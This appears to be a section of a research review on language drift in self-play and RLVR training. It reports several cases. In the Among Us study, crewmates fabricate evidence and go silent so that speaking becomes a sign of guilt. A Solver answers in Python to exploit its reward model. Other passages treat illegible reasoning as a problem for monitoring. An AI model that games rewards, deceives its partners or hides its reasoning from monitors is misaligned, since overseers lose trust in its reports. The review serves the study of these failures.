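Most of the agents described so far learned English from captions, translated talks or a few thousand dialogues, and the words they had barely learned were at particular risk of changing meaning in self-play. A large language model has seen almost every common word in thousands of contexts before it plays its first game. Researchers who train these models through conversation games still use many of the same anchors, including supervised updates, KL penalties, frozen partners and pictures. They usually want better reasoning or teamwork, so they report game scores and benchmark results. None of the main studies measures whether words kept their ordinary meanings, although some of the results provide indirect evidence.

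### What pretraining changes

The two-button game shows how much a good start can help. Suppose the speaker picks the wrong word in a fifth of rounds and the listener misreads a word in a fifth. If these errors are independent, both happen together in 4% of rounds, and each time the reward makes the swapped meaning more likely. If a stronger model makes each error only once in a thousand rounds, they coincide once in a million. Trial-and-error training can reinforce only what the agents try, so they are very unlikely to stumble on the swap. (Two copies of one model may share their errors, which would make coincidences more common than this.)

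Pretraining doesn't change the reward, which is still the same for English and for the swapped code. In some games, another way of talking gets a higher reward than English. Pretraining then gives less protection, because the first steps away from English already increase the reward. A large model can also describe the same thing in many true and fluent ways, and the choice among them can carry a private signal.

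### Supervised examples written by other models

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) mixed supervised data into self-play, much as the translation researchers had. In their game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a target word and tries to get the defender to say it without realizing, while the defender tries to work out the word and has one chance to guess it. In one sample game, where the word is "momentum", the attacker asks what keeps a ball moving in the same direction, the defender answers "its momentum", and the attacker wins. A program checks for the word and its variants, so the game needs no human judge.

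The researchers trained two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Each first imitated games that GPT-4 had played against itself, one for each of 30,000 target words. It then played against a copy of itself on about 50,000 words, trained on the winners' messages, and repeated this for three rounds. Slightly simplified, the self-play loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{play}} + 0.2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{Alpaca}}$$

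The first term makes the winners' messages more probable. The second is a KL penalty relative to the model at the start of the current round. It limits how far the model moves within a round, but the reference changes each round. The third is the cross-entropy on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers.

GPT-3 produced the Alpaca data, and GPT-4 produced the games that the models imitated. The supervised updates therefore train the models on another model's English, which is close to human English, but the models would also learn any odd habits in it. The Alpaca examples should preserve the ordinary use of common words, but they aren't about the game, so they don't show how a person would hint at "momentum".

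The table gives each model's overall score, which is the geometric mean of eight benchmarks, mostly tests of reasoning.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

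The third row gives results for the anchor without the game, and shows that the Alpaca data alone account for a good part of the first round's gain. Finding out what the anchor did for the language would require testing the game without the anchor. Cheng and colleagues varied the weights of the Alpaca data and the KL penalty, but they judged each setting only by the benchmark average, and a model could do well on these benchmarks and still use some words oddly when it talks to its copy.

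Games against GPT-4 are more informative. The models' win rate against it, averaged over both roles and 168 everyday words, rose with each round of self-play. GPT-4 didn't take part in self-play, so models that had developed private meanings for many common words should have had trouble both luring GPT-4 into saying the target word and understanding its hints. The rising win rate therefore makes widespread semantic drift unlikely, though the models had learned the game from GPT-4 and may have shared its habits. The researchers didn't test the models with people.

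The game also gives the players little reason to invent a shared code, because one player's gain is always the other's loss and no code can raise both rewards. Opposed rewards don't always prevent such codes, though. In one version of the item-splitting game, both copies still needed a valid deal, and they learned to invert their final entries together.

Other researchers use language models only as a source of examples. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) trains a team of agents to send messages similar to those that language-model agents wrote for the same kind of teamwork. Li and colleagues report that the resulting messages also worked with unfamiliar teammates and in new situations. Generating examples this way is far cheaper than recording people, but a language model that represents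 the environment incorrectly can produce fluent examples that don't fit the situation. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* similarly uses text from a language model to align compressed symbols with human concepts.

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents to describe what they observe and to interpret such descriptions. They too found that the agents cooperated better with new partners. In these projects, the examples give human meanings to messages that would otherwise have none, so success with new partners shows that agents can acquire a shared language. This success is weaker evidence about whether a model that already speaks English would keep it.

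### A KL penalty and a frozen crewmate

The clearest reports of language going wrong come from *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained RWKV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the surviving players each speak twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter.

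Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each surviving crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to the real imposter. The sum of these probabilities is *B*. Suppose a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.4, and the speaker earns 0.5. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, training tries to maximise

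$$r + (B_{\mathrm{after}}-B_{\mathrm{before}}) - 0.05\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + 3\log\pi_\theta(\text{imposter}) + \log\pi_\theta(\text{next observation})$$

Here *r* is the ordinary game reward, and the second term rewards persuasive messages. The third penalizes KL divergence from the original RWKV model. The fourth trains crewmates to identify the imposter from what they have seen and heard. The last trains them to predict the game's next report, such as "You see Player Green leaving to room 2".

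The fourth term ties listening to the facts of the game but doesn't tie words to their usual meanings. If crewmates always called the red player green, their partners would learn from this term to interpret "green" as red, just as the German listener learned to translate "punk" as "child". Sarkar and colleagues therefore keep one crewmate frozen. It learned to identify imposters from discussions that the original model wrote, and it doesn't adapt to later changes in its teammates' language. Its opinion also counts towards *B* while it survives, so a message that only the learning crewmates understand earns a smaller reward.

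During development, the researchers saw what could happen when an anchor was weak or missing.

| Problem | What the agents did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty too weak | Wrote random tokens after a few iterations and stopped improving | Careful tuning of the penalty |
| All crewmates learning together | Stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke | Freezing one crewmate |
| Tokens for game actions became too probable | Used those tokens in discussions | Predicting the next observation |

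The random tokens are structural drift, and they show that even a pretrained language model can lose its English quickly.

The crewmates' silence is closer to pragmatic drift, although it involves no words. They ended their turns with an empty line, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted it out. The crewmates won almost every game in the first iteration this way. Speaking had become a sign of guilt, whatever the speaker said, so a person who joined the crew and reported what they had seen would have been ejected.

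A KL penalty can be a weak defence against such a convention because a silent turn has so few tokens to penalise. Suppose the original model begins a turn with an empty line 1% of the time and the trained model always does. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(100) ≈ 0.23 per turn, whereas a win is worth 2 points more than a loss. The frozen crewmate is a better defence because it keeps talking, so the others can no longer treat speech as proof of guilt.

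These are observations from development, for which the researchers give no numbers. In their controlled comparisons, they removed the reward for persuasion and the training to identify the imposter, but kept the KL penalty and the frozen crewmate. Crewmates trained with both the persuasion reward and the identification training won about twice as often as those trained with the game reward alone. They won between 51% and 56% of games against imposters trained specifically to beat them.

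Sarkar and colleagues measure general English only with a standard test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity on this test rose from 6.2 to 7.3 after training to identify imposters, before any reward updates. They report no perplexity after self-play and no measure of word meaning. No people took part, and the frozen crewmate had been present throughout training, so it doesn't count as an unfamiliar partner.

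The crewmates also made up evidence. In one discussion, Player Green announces that Red has killed Blue, but Blue is still alive and speaks afterward. A false statement like this isn't semantic drift by itself. Like the negotiation agents' bluffs, it may even depend on listeners taking the words in their ordinary sense.

However, crewmates may have learned to treat any mention of Red as a request to vote Red out, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The researchers found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. A simple test would be to insert "Player Red is innocent" and see whether votes against Red rise or fall, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

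### A KL penalty when there is no secret to share

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, also use a KL penalty, in a game where the players have less to gain from a private code. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver's update favours answers that score above the average for the same instruction, and the Challenger earns more when that average is low. With learning rate and scaling left aside, the two losses are

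$$L_{\mathrm{Solver}} = -(R-\bar R)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{Challenger}} = -(V-\bar R)\log\pi_\theta(q) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)}$$

where *q* is the instruction, *a* the answer and *R* its score. $\bar R$ is the average score for that instruction, and *V* is the average over all the instructions in the batch.

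The researchers also rely on the penalty to stop the Challenger from winning with meaningless strings that nobody could answer. The penalty didn't always keep the game useful, though. In some early runs, the Solver began answering most requests in Python because the reward model used at the time scored this highly. This was a failure of the reward, not evidence that meanings had changed. The Python code still meant the same as before, but it was no use to someone who had asked about classrooms.

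To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to both players' rewards. A frozen copy of the original model gives each instruction and answer up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request or an answer that the user will understand. This copy resembles a fixed listener, except that it scores the exchange and doesn't act on it.

They did test this second anchor in a controlled comparison. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's. Ties count separately, so the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself.

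| Training | From the original model | From the model already trained on Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training on Alpaca instructions | 40.9% | Starting point: 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality score made little difference in the first setting but improved results by 3.1 points in the second. These runs used a newer reward model than the one that had favoured Python, so they don't show how well the score prevents that failure. Because all the runs kept the KL penalty, its separate effect remains unmeasured.

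The comparison provides little evidence about semantic drift, because the Challenger has no hidden information to pass on and the Solver's answers have to score well with an outside reward model. GPT-4o's preferences suggest that the answers stayed readable, but Kuba and colleagues didn't measure drift or ask people to judge the answers. Over training, the words in the sample instructions keep their usual meanings, but the requests become nearly impossible to fulfill. After 500 iterations the Challenger generates a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and after 1,500 it generates a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

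### Learning from successful conversations about pictures

A private code would be far more useful in the game in *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement* (Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that reads text and images, plays both the Describer and the Guesser. The Describer sees one picture. The Guesser sees that picture among three similar ones and asks up to three questions to identify it.

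When the Guesser picks correctly, the program repeats the final choice with the target in each of the four positions. It keeps the dialogue only if the Guesser is right every time, which would happen by pure chance once in 256 games. The model then trains on the dialogues that pass, with the loss

$$L = -\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{successful}}\;\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i}, \text{images})$$

This loss is the same cross-entropy as in a supervised update, but the model wrote the words itself. Training on it therefore makes any wording that succeeded in the game more probable, whether or not a person would have said it.

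Checking the choice with the pictures in different orders removes lucky guesses but can't remove a private code. If the two roles had agreed that "red" means a picture taken outdoors, the dialogue would lead to the same picture whatever the order. Konyushkova and colleagues warn that agents might invent a private vocabulary.

The researchers use early stopping as a safeguard. They track the model's loss on a small, unrelated set of images and text, and keep the version from just before this loss starts to rise, usually after about one pass through the data. This limits general damage to the model's language, but the unrelated set may not contain the words that have changed in the game. They didn't compare runs with and without early stopping.

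They did test the model on questions that people had written about other photos.

| Model | Game success, OpenImages photos | Yes/no questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4% | 73.0% | 56.0% |
| After games with DOCCI photos | 21.9% | 79.8% | 58.3% |
| After games with OpenImages photos | 23.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |

The question tests are some of the better evidence in these studies on whether words kept their meanings. A model that had changed the meanings of many common words, or swapped "yes" and "no", would answer people's questions badly. But the scores are averages, so they could rise by ten points even if a few words had changed meaning. The training was also very light, with only 275 question-and-answer pairs from the OpenImages games, so a new convention had little opportunity to form.

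A second experiment trained the model for longer, on pictures of robot arms doing household tasks. The Guesser had to tell apart two frames from recordings of the same task, so a single yes-or-no signal was enough. The success rate in the game rose from 14.4% to 40.2% after one round and 53.7% after two. On a separate test, where the model had to judge from the last frame whether the robot had finished, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 69.5% and then 73.0%.

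Much of the gain in the game depended on training the Guesser. When the model learned only from the Describer's answers, it reached 68% on the separate test but 17.9% in the game. The Guesser may have learned to ask better questions, and the published samples, such as "Is the drawer open?", are ordinary English. It may also have learned what its partner tends to mean by an answer. Having people play each role in turn would help distinguish these explanations, but the study includes no human players or unfamiliar partners.

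### Repetitive messages and changed meanings

Self-play can also make language less varied without changing what any word means. In a sample game from Cheng and colleagues, played after three rounds of training, the target word is "ray". The attacker asks three times, in almost the same words, which part of the sun's energy or light the defender associates with "the light that we see on Earth". The repetition is tedious, but the words have their usual meanings, and the defender eventually guesses "rays".

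Both players in that study also wrote shorter messages and finished sooner as training went on. The reward encouraged this, since under the researchers' formula the only turn of a one-turn win earns 0.56, while the last turn of a five-turn win earns 0.27. Shorter conversations are therefore weak evidence of a private code, because a player that had only become more efficient would produce them too.

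Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, studied the loss of variety directly. They trained two Qwen3 models by self-play on three games. One resembles Taboo, in another the players trade five kinds of goods, and in the third they split a sum of money under secret instructions. Each run had 400 training steps, with 128 samples of play per step. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero and mixed in no human text, so the runs had none of the usual safeguards against language drift.

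With existing training methods, the games soon began to end the same way. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the results,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{o}p_o\log p_o$$

where *p* is the share of wins, draws or losses. *H* is 1 when all three are equally common. It is about 0.10 when 98% of games are draws and the rest divide evenly, and it fell close to zero in the experiments. Learning then stalls, because an update depends on how far a result differs from the average, and every result is the average.

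Their remedy makes the usual outcome less attractive. When results have become uniform and steady, the program compares the common outcome with the highest recent average, and a rare outcome with the lowest. Suppose these averages are 0.3 and −0.4, and nearly every game is a draw, worth 0. At full strength, a draw then counts as −0.3 and a rare win as 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so training moves away from what the players have been doing.

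Wang and colleagues measured how similar the messages were by having another model turn each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The messages were more varied with the remedy than with the existing methods. Like a text-only language model's score, this measure can't detect a swap of "red" and "blue". The remedy doesn't encourage ordinary usage either, since an odd use of a word that led to a rare win would also earn the larger reward.

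The models also played against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models, which were not used in training. The table shows the average percentage of games won by the smaller Qwen model, which has four billion parameters.

| Training | Taboo-like game | Trading | Splitting money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 26.2 | 16.8 | 25.5 |
| Best existing method for each game | 45.9 | 20.7 | 27.9 |
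| With the remedy | 56.7 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

The gains over the untrained model suggest that the language stayed usable, since it is hard to trick GPT-5.1 into saying a secret word with messages it can't understand. But in the trading game, the existing methods' win rate against one of the Gemini models fell during training, while their reward in self-play rose. A private understanding between copies could produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues instead argue that the agents get stuck in poor strategies because there are so many possible ones. They didn't test the meanings of words or include human players, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

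Models can also become repetitive without further training. In *CORE*, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight open models talk in pairs for 5,760 dialogues and changed only the opening prompt. The models used an average of 1,059 different words when the prompt described a shared puzzle, 1,163 when it described a competitive negotiation and 1,699 when it described a casual conversation. The overall variety score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.16 for the puzzle, 0.15 for the negotiation and 0.25 for the casual conversation. Researchers who find dull, uniform messages after self-play therefore need to check how the same model talked under the same prompt before training.

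The Qwen models kept usable English without a KL penalty, whereas the Among Us crewmates produced random tokens when their penalty was too weak. Stronger pretraining may be part of the reason, but the two projects also differ in their rewards and learning rates. The crewmates share a reward and so can benefit from a common code, while the Qwen players have opposed rewards. The crewmates' learning rate was also 300 times higher (0.0003 versus 0.000001). Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between such different models, but a gap that large could by itself make one model lose its English much sooner than the other.

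## A 2026 result on the conflict between reward and stable language

Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, from October 2026, examines how far reward training can move a model's language. It studies a single model's written reasoning, unlike the conversation games, where models had partners to talk to. The paper matters for the anchors because Sullivan and Koller conclude that limiting language drift means limiting reward.

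In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model gets a question, often in maths, writes out its reasoning and submits an answer. A program rewards correct answers but never checks the reasoning, which can become strange. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, mention that GPT-6 Astra solves the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 while planning in its own algebraic shorthand.

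### Drift as distance from human text

For a question *x*, let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that human language gives to the reasoning *z* followed by the answer *y*, and π the model's probability for the same text. Sullivan and Koller define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = E_x\Big[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\Big]$$

This is a KL divergence averaged over the questions people ask. It is large when the model gives a low probability to things people would write, and infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability. Replay reduces this divergence, whereas the KL penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

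### The three theorems

The proofs assume that human language, the starting model and the source of the supervised examples all give every combination of reasoning and answer at least a tiny probability. Sullivan and Koller treat supervised fine-tuning as any sequence of models whose loss on the examples never rises, and RLVR as any sequence whose expected reward never falls, rather than modeling a particular algorithm.

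Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite upper bound. If *D* is the distribution of the examples, the drift on each question splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,D) + E_P\Big[\ln\frac{D}{\pi}\Big]$$

Training can't change the first part. The second part differs from the quantity that imitation reduces only in averaging over human language in general instead of the examples. Since *P*/*D* lies between two finite values, *r*_min and *r*_max, the second part is at most *r*_max KL(*D*‖π) + *r*_max − *r*_min. The supervised loss never rises, so KL(*D*‖π) can't rise on average. Another constant covers the difference between the training questions and the questions people ask.

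The bound may be too large to be useful. If each word of a 50-word solution is half as probable in the examples as in human language, *r*_max is at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A real training set also contains only a few solutions per question, so all other text has zero probability. The theorem therefore has to be applied to a wider distribution from which the set is a sample, and a model that overfits the sample could get worse on that distribution.

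Under RLVR there is no upper bound. For each question, the proof takes the reasoning that people are least likely to write and attaches the correct answer. If π* always produces this text, the models

$$\pi_n = \tfrac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \tfrac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

move steadily from the starting model towards it. Expected reward never falls along the way, while the probability of every ordinary solution shrinks to zero and drift grows without limit. This proves that the reward permits such a path. It doesn't show that training would take it, and a model that learns from its own attempts would hardly ever sample such improbable text to begin with.

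By the third theorem, for any finite limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. A model with the highest possible reward gives wrong answers zero probability. Human language gives them some probability, so this model's drift is infinite, and the best model within the limit must have a lower reward. Mixing a little of the highest-reward model into that model raises its reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the limit, because no model within the limit has a higher reward than the best one.

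### A perfect score counts as drift

The third proof depends on the answers and requires no change in wording. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model reproduces their correct solutions in the usual proportions but never their wrong ones. Every sentence it writes is one that a person would write, with its ordinary meaning. The model earns full reward, yet its drift is infinite because it never makes the mistakes people make. If it still made those mistakes 1% of the time, its drift would be only 0.14, and at 0.01% it would be 0.60.

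Sullivan and Koller suggest that, in frontier RLVR training, reasoning can't become easier to monitor without harming performance. The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, because the loss of reward it proves can come entirely from having to match human errors.

The theorems cover changes of meaning only where these make human text less probable. If people write "red" in a problem about red marbles and the model writes "blue", drift rises. It also rises if the model changes its layout or makes fewer mistakes. Replacing a rare word barely affects drift. If the word occurs in one solution in 10,000 and the model makes those solutions a thousand times less probable, drift rises by about 0.0007.

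### What follows for supervised updates and KL penalties

The proof of the upper bound needs only a limit on the supervised loss, so it can be extended to training that mixes the two kinds of update. Suppose training maximises the reward minus α times the supervised loss *C*, and this total never gets worse. If the reward *R* lies between 0 and 1, then

$$C_n \le C_0 + \frac{R_n - R_0}{\alpha} \le C_0 + \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

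Drift therefore has an upper bound, and a larger α lowers that bound. But the bound may be far above the point where the language becomes unusable, and real updates don't improve the total at every step, so the result is compatible with the late collapse of replay in the translation game.

The same calculation shows that a KL penalty with weight β limits the divergence to 1/β, but this doesn't limit drift as Sullivan and Koller define it. If the reference model writes "child" 90% of the time and "kid" 10%, a model that drops "kid" has a divergence of only 0.11 in the direction the penalty measures, but an infinite divergence in the other direction. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a more harmful case, in which a model settles on a few shortcuts that the reference already used and loses other useful ways of reasoning, while the penalty stays small. To counter this, it adds anchor samples from outside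 the current model.

A finite limit on divergence can allow full reward if the divergence is measured in the same direction as in the penalty. A model that keeps only the reference's correct solutions, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the reference's chance of being right. This is 2.8 if the reference solves a problem 6% of the time, and 13.8 if it succeeds once in a million attempts. New and difficult tasks therefore require the model to move further from the reference, though the words in the correct solutions can keep their meanings.

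A KL penalty may also protect grammar better than it protects individual meanings. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses a model that earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Because the penalty adds up over words, changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing all of the reasoning. By the same logic, swapping one word per solution should incur a much smaller penalty than breaking the grammar throughout.

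### School maths with three small models

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained each model separately with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in all. The untrained models kept inventing further questions after answering, so the table gives the accuracy of both their first and last answers.

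| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Untrained, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility difference, readers from other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
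| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The program scored only the last answer. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop once it had answered, so it could already do much of the task. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve problems they had mostly failed before.

Nobody can compute the distance from human language directly, so the researchers measured legibility. They cut each solution at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-trained models then predicted the final answer from each partial solution, without seeing the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the submitted answer, even when that answer was wrong. The differences in the table are areas between the legibility curves, and a negative number means that the RLVR text was harder to follow.

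RLVR produced less legible reasoning than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Gemma, but made almost no difference in Qwen. This fits the hypothesis that drift arises when a task is new to the model. But the evidence comes from three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in ways besides its skill at maths. Training the same model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test.

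Legibility also depends on factors other than language. The supervised models imitated GSM8K's own solutions, a style the readers may have seen in training. In one sample, the RLVR-trained Llama uses words with their usual meanings but lists how many customers bought DVDs before calculating anything, so a reader given only the first half has less to work with.

In other samples, the same model writes "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25, and Gemma gives Lily 100 friends instead of 50 but still reaches the correct total for Lily and Amy. These could be altered notation or mistakes. A supervised Gemma model also wrote "10 - 15 = 5". The researchers didn't count such cases.

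They did check that the models relied on their written reasoning. Replacing it with a solution to another problem made the probability of the original answer much lower, by roughly 0.6 in the RLVR-trained Llama runs.

### Different seeds, different language

In the lower rows of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained with the same method. Llama and Gemma runs trained by RLVR understood each other less well than the supervised runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a second model trained the same way isn't a reliable monitor for the first.

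The supervised runs, however, had all imitated the same human solutions, so they should find each other's solutions unusually easy to read. The comparison doesn't show how well the RLVR runs would have understood each other before training. The RLVR runs' disadvantage was smaller with readers from other seeds than with outside readers, which suggests that some of the change may have been shared across seeds. Having each run read its own solutions as well would help test for private conventions, which should make a run's solutions easier for that run to read than for the others.

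### When less drift costs little reward

The third theorem compares the best possible models under different limits on drift. Training rarely finds the best model, so an anchor may improve both the language and the reward. In the translation game, the anchored agents produced better English and German than the unanchored ones. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how large the trade-off is in practice, and their experiments don't test it.

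Jiao and colleagues test this more directly with tandem training, in which a model learns to solve problems together with a frozen partner. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had used it to make a maths model drop a special notation that its partner didn't use. The share of solutions with this notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates, and the model remained more accurate than its partner.

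In Jiao and colleagues' version, both models start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At the start of each word, a coin flip decides which one continues the text. Only one model learns from the reward, and the other stays frozen. The table shows the percentage of competition maths problems solved in at least one of four attempts. The last column gives the frozen model's cross-entropy on the trained model's reasoning, where a lower value means the reasoning is more predictable to that model.

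| Training | Alone | Taking turns with frozen model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 55.6 | 52.4 | 0.129 |
| RLVR, stopped earlier | 53.1 | 50.6 | 0.114 |
| RLVR with weak KL penalty | 55.2 | 52.1 | 0.131 |
| RLVR with strong KL penalty | 50.2 | 49.2 | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.118 |

The strong KL penalty made the reasoning more predictable but lowered the solo score by 5.4 points. Tandem training achieved most of that gain in predictability and lost only 0.7 points, well within the standard error of about 2, so the size of the loss depended on the anchor. Words can still change meaning in predictable text, though, and Jiao and colleagues note that the frozen model may sometimes succeed by reasoning partly on its own.

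Reward training may also keep a model closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning does, even though only supervised fine-tuning has an upper bound. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science and tool use, without a KL penalty. At similar scores on the new task, the reward-trained models had moved less and kept more of their earlier abilities. The researchers attribute this to the models learning from their own attempts, which are already fairly probable. *Retaining by Doing* also found less forgetting with reward training, in both Llama and Qwen models.

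*RL's Razor* is compatible with the theorems because they concern the maximum possible drift. Its experiments agree with a theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which training without a KL penalty settles on the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. This favors ordinary wording if it is among those strategies. Sullivan and Koller accept this for familiar tasks but expect more drift when the model has to discover a new strategy.

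*Sparse but Critical* found that RLVR substantially changes only a small fraction of a model's word-by-word predictions, so even a small average change could affect an important word.

### Are better models harder to follow?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial solutions from 12 reasoning models. More accurate reasoning models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, ranked first. Since the models differ in many ways, the correlation doesn't show that reward training made the reasoning less useful.

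*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), by Clark, Martin and Mahowald, examined conversational text instead of reasoning. Frontier models overused rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs and other constructions that are hard to process. The Physics arXiv Blog article *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that training for maths, code and reasoning favours dense text. These features make text harder to read but don't show that words have changed meaning.

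Some earlier evidence of illegible reasoning has not held up. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose reported nonsensical phrases and random words in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 results. Nostalgebraist still thinks the strange wording of OpenAI's o3 is a different phenomenon.
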